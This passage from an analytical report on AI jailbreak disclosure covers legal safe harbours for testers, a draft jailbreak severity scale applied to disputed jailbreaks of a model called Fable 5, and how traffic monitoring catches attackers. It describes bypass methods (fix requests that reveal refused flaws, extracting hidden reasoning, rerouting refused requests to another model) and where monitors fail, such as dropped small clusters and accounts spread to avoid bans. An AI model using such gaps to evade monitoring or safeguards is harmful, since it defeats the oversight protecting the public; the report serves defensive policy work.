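Researchers also worry about criminal law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. According to CyberScoop, the Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the act over good-faith security research. This helps, but it is only a policy about when federal prosecutors bring charges, so it does not stop a company from suing or bind prosecutors in other countries. It is also unclear whether "security research" includes getting a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, since the researcher has not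 broken into anything.

American copyright law adds another uncertainty because it restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. A chatbot's refusal doesn't look much like such a lock, but a researcher who can't afford a lawyer may not want to risk a legal dispute over it.

Some material is illegal to possess for any reason. The most important example is sexual images of children, which someone testing an image generator's safeguards might produce by accident. Sending the evidence to the developer could also be an offence, so a researcher who follows the usual advice to include enough evidence to reproduce the flaw could make the legal problem worse. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 reporting systems, the AI Incident Database, gave reporters any guidance on this.

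### What a safe harbour covers

A company can remove part of this risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith within its rules. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* recommends that companies clearly state that they consider such research authorised. Computer-misuse laws mostly concern access without authorisation, which is much harder for anyone to allege if the company authorised the test in advance.

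Protection for testing AI models has lagged behind protection for ordinary security research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged their work. On January 20, 2026, HackerOne launched a safe harbour for AI research, which companies can adopt alongside its older one for security research (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that the new safe harbour is meant to cover AI safety research and other work on unintended behaviour, as well as conventional security flaws.

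Anthropic's closed disclosure policy shows why a separate version is useful. Anthropic promised not to take legal action over research that followed the policy, but the policy excluded red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models. In the same document, Anthropic welcomed jailbreak reports by email, so suing someone for sending one would have been strange, but the promise did not clearly cover that person. Anthropic also kept the "sole determination" of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. HackerOne's record of the programme listed its older safe harbour as applying and left the entry for the AI version blank.

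Suppose a researcher, Maya, tests a chatbot made by Developer A, which has promised not to take legal action over good-faith testing of its models. She uses her own account, finds a jailbreak that produces detailed answers about chemical weapons, and reports it. The table shows how far the promise protects her.

| What might happen | Does the promise protect Maya? |
|---|---|
| Developer A wants to sue her for breaking its terms of use | Yes, if she followed the testing rules |
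| Developer A's monitoring system suspends her account | Only if the promise also exempts testers from the usage rules |
| She tries the jailbreak on Developer B's model, and B objects | No, because A can't authorise tests of B's model |
| A prosecutor investigates her | Not directly, but A's authorisation is evidence in her favour |
| She publishes the method before the fix | Probably not, since most testing rules forbid this |
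| She has signed A's NDA and tells a government agency | Not unless the NDA allows it |
| She has saved material that is illegal to possess | No |

Companies can broaden these promises. GitHub, the code-hosting company, promises not to sue researchers or notify law enforcement over good-faith or accidental violations of its bounty policy. It also gives them a limited exemption from its other site rules, which would help with Maya's account. If a flaw affects another company, GitHub may pass on the technical details, but only after it tells the researcher and gets the other company to commit not to take legal action. A similar arrangement between AI developers would help people like Maya, because many jailbreaks work on several companies' models.

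A promise not to ban testers is hard to keep if an automated system bans accounts. Under its old policy, Anthropic asked people testing its websites and applications to register with a HackerOne email address and to label their requests with their HackerOne username. Similar labels for jailbreak testing could let staff check whether an account belongs to a known researcher before closing it. Because attackers might register too, developers should still review labelled traffic, and could limit how many detailed answers a tester may collect before sending a report.

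A researcher who asks for money can also lose this protection. Anthropic's safe harbour covered only people who reported flaws unconditionally, without threats and without demanding payment for the details. These rules are a sensible guard against extortion, but when no bounty covers the flaw, they leave a researcher like Maya with little bargaining power, because she can't safely ask what her jailbreak is worth before she hands it over.

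### Do developers avoid keeping records?

Developers also face legal risk, since a report on file could later help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this risk is why some reports go unanswered, and say it also pushes finders into bounty programs, where an NDA can silence them.

Their evidence is indirect, and from outside, a company with an understaffed team would look the same as one trying not to know about flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also helped to develop FLARE-AI, which makes it easier to send them written reports. Companies that were trying not to know about flaws would be unlikely to do that, although helping to design a form is much easier than acting on the reports submitted through it.

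Internal emails that came out in a lawsuit could settle the question. Comparing how the same company handles different kinds of report could also settle it. If the company promptly acknowledged reports of minor jailbreaks but ignored reports of serious danger, understaffing would be a poor explanation.

An NDA would not protect a developer much against such a lawsuit, because a court can order the company to hand over documents the NDA covers. It is more effective at keeping the same information from customers, other developers and the press.

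## How the severity of a jailbreak is judged

A developer that takes jailbreak reports by email and pays testers may receive more reports than its staff can handle at once, so they have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Suppose a team can confirm and fix one jailbreak a week, and a dangerous one arrives just after four trivial ones. The dangerous jailbreak stays open for five weeks if the team works in order of arrival, but for only one week if the team grades reports as they arrive and starts with the worst. If the team mistakes a dangerous jailbreak for a trivial one, the report goes to the back of the queue and the jailbreak stays open longer.

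Companies and governments also need a way to agree on how serious a finding is. In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took Fable 5 offline for 19 days. When Anthropic announced the model's return, it complained that there was no agreed standard for developers to decide which findings to tackle first or for governments to decide when to act. It published a draft standard within days.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

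Anthropic is developing the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Its levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant three, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1, so a team would need to deal with it before a dozen CJS-1 reports.

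Judges score each jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores to get an initial level.

| Axis | What judges assess | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners, public exploit kits or other available models already do as much | Expert-level results, or a big speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
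| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

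Capability gain runs from 0 to 4. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the middle of the discoverability axis is for techniques that ordinary red-teaming would find.

Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes a skilled prompter all day but produces an exploit few people could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Judges should also lower the capability gain score if the model produces many results and only some work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to tell which.

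If the capability gain is zero, judges grade the jailbreak CJS-0 without considering the other axes. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which judges may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak may have produced something alarming in itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. The developer may have no way to block it soon. Or the jailbreak may be much worse when combined with another that the developer hasn't fixed yet.

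Mitchell describes two of Anthropic's examples, one from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is a CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is a CJS-0.

Because the scores are added, a one-point difference in capability gain can move a jailbreak from the bottom of the scale to near the top. Suppose all four axes ran from 0 to 4. A broad, effortless, public jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability would be a CJS-0. If a judge decided that it gave them a slight advantage and scored the gain as 1, the total would be 13 out of 16. The distinction between no gain and a little gain is probably the hardest for judges to draw, and it matters more than any other on the scale.

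#### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the gain axis with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. Attackers could use this flaw in a logging tool, which a huge number of programs relied on, to run their own code on other people's servers.

If no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell in December 2021, as Anthropic assumes, a jailbreak used to find it would have provided a large capability gain. If the jailbreak worked only on this flaw, it would have scored 0 for breadth, lowering its total. But judges could then have raised the severity level, because Log4Shell was a hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, which Anthropic gives as a reason for doing so.

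Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak producing the same answer would give an attacker nothing new, and its grade would be CJS-0. A grade therefore needs a date, and a developer may have to revise it as other tools improve.

The gain in this example is easier to score in hindsight than it would have been in 2021, when someone would have had to establish that no other tool could find the flaw. That takes time, and the flaw remains dangerous while they check.

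#### What the axes leave out

None of the four axes covers whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, which is perhaps the most useful fact for a team deciding what to fix right away. Software security has had the same problem with its standard severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) recounts that US government agencies long set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a decision method that considers such factors.

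In the worst cases, Anthropic plans to consider whether attackers are using the jailbreak. It has promised to start on preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and its example is one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It has not published response times for the lower levels.

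Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know every customer's set-up, so it could grade each jailbreak for the riskiest common use and let customers adjust the grade. Resilient Cyber doubts most would, since few adjusted their CVSS scores.

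There is no equivalent scale for biology or chemistry, yet a technique often works in more than one subject, so a jailbreak with a modest CJS grade could be far worse outside computing. 0DIN, the bounty company, grades jailbreaks with its own system, JEF. Its *JEF Framework Expansion* explains that after a year of sorting submissions, 0DIN added more test subjects because attackers kept taking a technique that worked for drugs and reusing it for biological weapons.

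In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft, and it is unclear whether any other company uses it to grade jailbreaks.

### Fable 5 from release to return

The events that prompted the scale also show how hard it would be to apply. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and had approved its release.

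#### Pliny's claim

ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Faces Jailbreak Claims and Security Concerns* (2026) dates Pliny the Liberator's claim to have jailbroken the model to June 10 and Anthropic's denial to June 12. Pliny posted the model's answers and what he said was its system prompt.

In its reply to SecurityWeek, Anthropic argued that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It also said it had reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous content.

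This definition is unusually narrow because it excludes merely talking a model out of its refusals. Refusal training is also a safeguard, so someone who gets past it has jailbroken the model in the ordinary sense. A severity scale makes the argument over the word less important. If Pliny's hacking answers contained only public information, as Anthropic maintained, both sides could call this a CJS-0 jailbreak. They might still disagree about whether the information was public, and the scale would not cover the answers about chemistry and explosives.

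#### The Amazon report and the directive

Amazon's researchers had found a different technique. Kahn (2026) writes in *'Fix this code'* that it is unclear why Amazon decided to test Fable 5 or when it first contacted Anthropic about the problem.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

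Mowshowitz's *The Once and Future Fable 3* (2026) says the government gave 90 minutes' notice, which is enough time to switch a model off but far too little to train and test a new classifier. Mowshowitz thinks the government's case was nonsense, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down while it argued, to set a precedent for when the danger is real.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

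Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies. One expert said the department had never used the law this way. Other specialists doubted that it applied, because customers use the models remotely and nobody exports them.

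Lutnick's grounds concern who might use the models and don't establish how much the jailbreak would have helped them. Members of Congress asked for the factual basis of the finding and an explanation of the technical evaluation in a June 18 letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). A month later, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, had testified that other agencies had not reviewed the measure and weren't legally required to.

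The government may have had other reasons. According to Tom's Hardware, the news site Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The two sides were already in dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, although Sacks denied any connection. If concerns like these drove the decision, a better severity score would not have changed it.

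#### The return

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. The model returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

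Anthropic also reported that researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is reassuring about Fable 5 in general, particularly as it comes from the department that had restricted the model, but it does not establish how severe Amazon's jailbreak was. Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, and the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

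### Grading the Amazon finding

Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's research, gives the most detailed public description of it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to look for the flaws but agreed to write fixes, which could reveal the flaws to an attacker who compared the repaired code with the original.

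The technique was a bypass, because Fable 5 refused a direct request and then gave much the same information in response to a different one. Anthropic itself calls it a minor jailbreak. Moussouris concludes that it was not a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. She is right about its value to defenders, but that value doesn't change the fact that it got around the model's refusal.

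The best evidence on the capability gain is Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were among the models that identified the same flaws. Eight models reproduced the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that other public models could find the flaws without any jailbreak.

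The table sets out how two reasonable judges might grade the finding.

| Axis | Reason for a low score | Reason for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | Known and planted flaws may have been too easy to reveal Fable 5's advantage |
| Breadth | It helps with finding flaws, and only one exploit resulted | The request works on any code and on many kinds of flaw |
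| Ease of weaponization | Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to turn the fixes into test scripts | The prompt takes no skill at all |
| Discoverability | A trusted company found it and did not publish it | Anyone might type it by accident, and the press soon described it |

A judge who accepts Anthropic's comparison scores the gain as 0 and rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without considering the other axes. If another judge suspects a slight advantage, they must also score those axes, where an effortless and widely known technique scores high. A one-point difference on the first axis could therefore put their ratings several levels apart.

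The draft's discoverability row also allows conflicting scores. Before the press described the technique, a judge could have scored it 0 because Amazon, a trusted reporter, was keeping it secret, or given it full marks because it was so easy to find. Full marks would have been safer, because an attacker could have found the same request without Amazon disclosing it.

Moussouris argued that developers should leave the behaviour alone because nobody could meaningfully fix it. But under the draft, the lack of any quick way to block a jailbreak is a reason to raise its grade, so her argument unintentionally supports a higher one. It isn't clear whether judges may raise the grade when they have already stopped at zero.

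On the published evidence, CJS-0 is the most reasonable grade. Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter that partly supports this grade. Its signatories argued that AI models had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's research, so the other signatories could vouch only for how common the ability was.

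Anthropic took the finding seriously enough to train a new classifier, even though this made Fable 5 less useful to innocent users. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that Fable 5 now hands ordinary coding and debugging to a weaker model. She had correctly predicted this drawback, but the behaviour turned out to be easier to block than she had claimed. The government's reaction evidently mattered more than the technical severity, and a severity scale can prevent that only if governments use it too.

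### Should existing tools be the baseline?

The grade of zero assumes that a jailbreak is only as dangerous as what it adds to the tools attackers already have. The practical case for this is strong. If a criminal can get the same answer from another model, blocking it in Fable 5 prevents little crime and deprives defenders of a useful tool. A developer that ignored those existing tools would also have to treat textbook examples as emergencies.

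But a demonstration may not reveal everything a jailbreak makes possible. Mowshowitz gives the best version of this objection as an analogy: if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the keeper should worry that the bear got out, even though it attacked nobody. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 easy flaws to find, but the technique might have worked equally well on difficult ones that only a model of its class could find.

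Mowshowitz doesn't think this happened, and he proposes an experiment to settle the question. It would use real code with an unpatched flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can't. People who don't know where the flaw is would try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with the reported technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the technique would add nothing to what the weaker models can already do.

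Testing the technique on one flaw would not be enough. Even if it failed on 20 such flaws, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, by the same reasoning as for a bounty that finds no jailbreaks. The tests would also have to be run somewhere secure, since each one could produce a working attack on software in use. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

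How reliably each model succeeds also matters. A model that finds a flaw once in twenty tries and one that finds it every time can both be said to "identify" it, but an attacker scanning thousands of programs would much prefer the second. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends measuring changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment and the expertise required. Mitchell's account of the CJS scale suggests that savings in time, resources or expertise should count as capability gain. Anthropic named the models it compared but didn't report how many attempts each needed, so its published results can't rule out a gain in reliability.

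CSIS also advises evaluators to consider what a particular attacker already has. An intelligence agency with its own hackers would gain nothing from help with simple, known flaws, whereas a novice might gain a little. But the agency could gain more than the novice from a jailbreak that unlocked everything Mythos can do, because the novice might not know how to use the results. Lutnick's letter concerned military intelligence users, who probably had the least to gain from Amazon's technique.

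The baseline can rise to a dangerous level over time. Suppose each new model finds 20% more flaws than the last. A judge who compares each jailbreak only with the previous model will see a small gain every time. After six releases, though, attackers will have a tool that finds about three times as many flaws, and each developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little. Judges could guard against this by also comparing each jailbreak with a fixed reference, such as the tools available in a particular year. They would then know both whether a fix would make a difference today and how far attackers had progressed since that year.

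The baseline can also fall. If OpenAI tightened the safeguards on GPT-5.5, an answer it used to give might become available only by jailbreaking Fable 5. An open-weight model is a more dependable comparison, because nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

A low grade also shouldn't stop engineers from studying a jailbreak, since attackers can build on it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of a Fable 5 jailbreak that AISI developed within hours. It worked for a single exchange at first, but within days AISI had extended it to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The existing-tools baseline is therefore a good guide to how much harm a jailbreak can do now, which a team needs to know to decide what to fix immediately, but a poorer guide to what the same weakness might lead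 to later.

### Developers grading their own failures

Anthropic's staff judged Pliny's claim and Amazon's report themselves, when a high severity rating would have embarrassed the company or helped keep its best public model offline. They may well have been right both times, but outsiders had good reason to want a second opinion.

The problem goes beyond Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FAR.AI, despite all its contacts, finds that companies "contest severity" and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Some of those disputes must be legitimate, since testers also have an interest in making their findings sound important. Outside testers can't easily win these disputes, because the developer has the traffic data and makes the final decision.

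Judges may raise a level but not lower it, which offers some protection because a developer can't calculate a CJS-3 and then reduce it to a CJS-1. But a developer can still score the capability gain as zero at the start, which would end the grading before anyone considered the other axes.

Resilient Cyber suggests moving the scale to a neutral body, and proposes OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI. It favours OWASP, which is already developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The essay's author is a founding member of AIVSS and so isn't neutral on the choice, but the reasoning is sound, because a company's rivals and critics are more likely to trust a scale that the company doesn't control. Neutral ownership would also reduce the risk that every developer and regulator invents a different scale. It would not by itself change who applies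 the scale to a particular jailbreak.

CNAS proposes that the government judge severity through a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency. Staff would take in reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, try them on other companies' models and assess the risk. They would grade universality (how many requests and subjects the jailbreak works on), depth (whether it survives long conversations and agent tasks), unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce it). The government would then match its response to the grade, from asking for a patch to cutting off public access. The CJS axes have no direct counterpart to depth, but AISI's work on Fable 5 suggests they should.

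Government testers could compare models from several companies and would have no product to protect, but governments have their own interests. According to Kahn, Axios quoted an unnamed source as saying that officials distrusted Moussouris's review partly because they considered her a "radical Democrat". A technical grade from CAISI would matter only if the officials in charge felt bound by it, and in June Lutnick acted without consulting other agencies. CNAS expects the process only to inform the government's decisions.

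0DIN grades jailbreaks independently of the developers. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how many companies' models a technique affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are. The score doesn't include a comparison with existing tools, so 0DIN and Anthropic could disagree sharply about the same jailbreak. If a technique got the same harmful answer from eight models, 0DIN would grade it as more severe because so many products were vulnerable, but a CJS judge might grade it CJS-0 because the answer was widely available. 0DIN's approach is better for deciding whom to warn, while Anthropic's is better for deciding whether fixing one model would do any good. 0DIN also earns its money from jailbreaks, so it isn't a disinterested judge either.

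Developers could make their grades more credible without waiting for a new institution. They could publish the score on each axis, the models they compared and how often each one succeeded, while keeping the prompts and harmful answers secret. They could also record the score the finder would have given. If the two scores differ by more than one level, CAISI or AISI could repeat the comparison. This would take only a few outside tests a year if such disputes are rare. Meanwhile, the developer should start on a fix, using the higher grade, because attackers could use the jailbreak before the repeat test is finished.

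## How monitoring deployed traffic changes the speed of discovery

Pliny's and Amazon's jailbreaks of Fable 5 became known because the finders disclosed them. A criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, so a reporting channel or bounty is unlikely to uncover it. The developer of a hosted model can still discover it by monitoring traffic.

### How a suspicious conversation reaches an investigator

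Monitoring begins with the live classifiers. When one blocks a request, the developer also learns which account sent the suspicious request. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* describes two stages in Fable 5's defences against hacking. The first checks the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer) for signs of misuse. A second classifier makes the final decision on anything flagged.

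Blocked requests are useful evidence because attackers rarely succeed on the first try. In the public bounty for Fable 5, testers made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. Even an attacker who needed only 500 attempts per jailbreak on the live product, a hundredth of the bounty's average, would leave hundreds of suspicious requests. But someone who copies a finished jailbreak leaves no such trail.

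The next step is offline review of stored conversations, using classifiers that can take a whole conversation into account. These classifiers give attackers no immediate feedback, so it is hard to find a jailbreak that gets past them by trial and error.

Grouping similar conversations helps staff notice patterns that no single chat would reveal. Anthropic's tool for this is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio, describes how the tool works. A language model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries into clusters, drops the small clusters and writes a description of each remaining one. Another model grades each description from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. An analyst can browse the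 resulting clusters without reading anyone's chats.

Clio protects privacy by dropping small clusters, but this could hide a new jailbreak. It drops clusters with too few chats (*CLIOPATRA* gives fewer than 50 as an example) or too few users. The results would therefore omit a jailbreak that 40 people each try once, or one that a single small group uses 5,000 times. Clustering under these rules can find a jailbreak only after it has become fairly popular. An enforcement team could remove the cut-offs, but its analysts would then be looking at the activity of a few identifiable people.

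Other signals come from the account itself. A new account may have a randomly generated email address, pay with a stolen card or connect through the same relay as accounts the developer has already banned. High volume can also be a signal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or nearly 700 per account. They were using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation, and a single request made for this purpose can look ordinary.

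Some frauds also can't be detected from a single exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of dating apps on which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and talked with at least 25,000 real ones over two weeks in April. The apps' instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-playing product, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

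Human investigators decide what the evidence means. In May 2026 a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to spread more easily and evade the immune system. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, as intended, but staff looked further because a military institute was going to do the work. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Only the investigation revealed that, when Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform got round the classifier by sending the request to a competitor's model.

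Developers also look for jailbreaks outside their own systems. Anthropic, for example, pays other companies to watch public forums and black markets. A forum post may contain the whole method, so the developer doesn't have to reconstruct it, but attackers can read the post too. Staff also have to check the post's claims. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the bypass of Fable 5's hacking restrictions as fact, but Anthropic disputed that anyone had obtained dangerous help. A developer that has stored conversations can search them for the method and see what people got from it, as Anthropic did after Pliny's posts.

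### The odds of catching an attacker

Suppose that monitoring flags each harmful request, and a reviewer recognises it, with probability *p*. If each request is independent of the others, the chance of detecting the attacker by request *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The last column of the table is based on the novice from the safety case discussed earlier, who needs 90 answers and asks for three a day.

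| Chance of detecting each request | Half of attackers caught by | 95% caught by | Caught within 90 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Request 69 | Request 299 | 60% |
| 5% | Request 14 | Request 59 | 99% |
| 10% | Request 7 | Request 29 | Over 99.9% |

Even the weakest of these monitors would catch half of such novices by day 23, a week before they finished. But it would have only about a 5% chance of catching someone who needed five answers.

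These odds are too optimistic, because a technique that fools a classifier once tends to fool it again. Suppose a monitor detects 10% of harmful requests on average, but 20% of those made with half of all techniques and none of those made with the other half. After 29 requests from each attacker, it will have caught about 50% of attackers, not 95%, and it will never catch the rest. Uneven detection always gives worse odds over many requests than even detection with the same average, because much of the extra detection falls on attackers the monitor would have caught anyway.

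Attackers make the problem worse by abandoning techniques that get them blocked, so the techniques still in use are mostly ones the live classifier misses. A developer that measures *p* on last year's attacks will probably overestimate how well it can detect this year's.

A second check helps if it misses different attacks from the first. If offline review detects 5% of the requests that the live classifier always misses, it will catch 99% of the attackers who need 90 answers. However, a larger classifier trained on the same examples may miss the same attacks. *Clio* (2024) raises a similar concern about its own privacy protections, since personal details are more likely to survive several stages of filtering if the stages' failures are correlated.

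An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts. With *p* at 1%, someone who makes ten requests from each of nine accounts has only about a 10% chance of losing any given account. After a ban, they can keep using the other eight unless staff realise the accounts are linked. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious relay accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

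### A hundred attacks in a hundred million conversations

A developer can easily raise *p* by flagging more conversations, if it doesn't mind false alarms. But attacks are so rare that false alarms can far outnumber them. If a service has 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are real attacks, a classifier that catches every attack but wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations will produce about 100,000 false alarms a day. The table shows the effect of adding a second, slower check that clears 99% of the false alarms but also misses 10% of the attacks.

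| Stage | Innocent conversations | Attacks | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 99,999,900 | 100 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the first classifier | About 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Still flagged after the second check | About 1,000 | 90 | 8% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, reading everything the first classifier flagged would take more than 1,000 people working eight hours a day. Reading what remains after the second check would take about a dozen.

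The false-alarm rate assumed in this example is not too high, since Anthropic's most accurate published classifier system still refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. But the example probably overstates the accuracy of the second check. The innocent conversations that the first classifier flags include the hardest ones to judge, such as a toxicologist's questions about poisons, and the second may well flag those too.

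Fable 5's wide safety margin fills the reviewers' queue with harmless requests. The stricter classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report may therefore have made real attacks harder to pick out. Anthropic probably helped reviewers as well as biologists when it relaxed the biology classifier.

Counting flags by account reduces false alarms. If the 100 million conversations come from 5 million users with 20 each, and false alarms occur at random, only about 940 innocent users will be flagged more than once in a day. An attacker who keeps trying will soon have one of the few accounts with several flags. In practice, a professional who tests companies' security with permission may be flagged every day, so repeated flags are a reason to investigate but not proof of bad intent.

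### What monitoring has found, and how quickly

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Many of the people involved simply used Claude for work that its safeguards did not block. The closest the report comes to describing a new jailbreak found through monitoring is in its section on distillation.

Claude does not show users its raw reasoning, partly so that competitors can't train on it. Anthropic's investigators found that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had a way to make Claude reveal it. The method harms Anthropic's business more directly than it harms the public, but it uses prompts to get a model past a safeguard, and nobody was going to report it. Anthropic said it was introducing new defences in response.

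Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A monitoring team that notices such a test early gets a warning before the main attack and can see which techniques it needs to block. Anthropic doesn't say whether its staff noticed the test before the campaign began.

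It also does not say how long the method used by Moonshot and DeepSeek had worked before investigators understood it. Between May and July 2026 it attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot's distillation, so detection evidently did not end the activity quickly. Part of the delay may have been deliberate, since tracing accounts to an organisation means watching them for a while.

Other cases give a rough idea of how long misuse can last.

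- Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key that gave access to an AI model through a company's account. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
- A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about making bird flu better adapted to mammals. The researcher used two of Anthropic's weaker models, which lacked the stronger biology classifiers, so there was no need for a jailbreak.
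- A reseller's account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days on behalf of more than a dozen customers. One of them drafted an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox in about an hour.

Some attacks are over much sooner than that. One of the ShinyHunters intruders went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Detecting such an intruder after three weeks protects later victims but is too late to help the first one.

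Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos in these cases, except in one involving distillation. The best explanation may be that Fable's safeguards drive attackers away. Staff at Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they considered the safeguards weaker. But Anthropic would also have found nothing if an attacker had a jailbreak that the monitors couldn't recognise.

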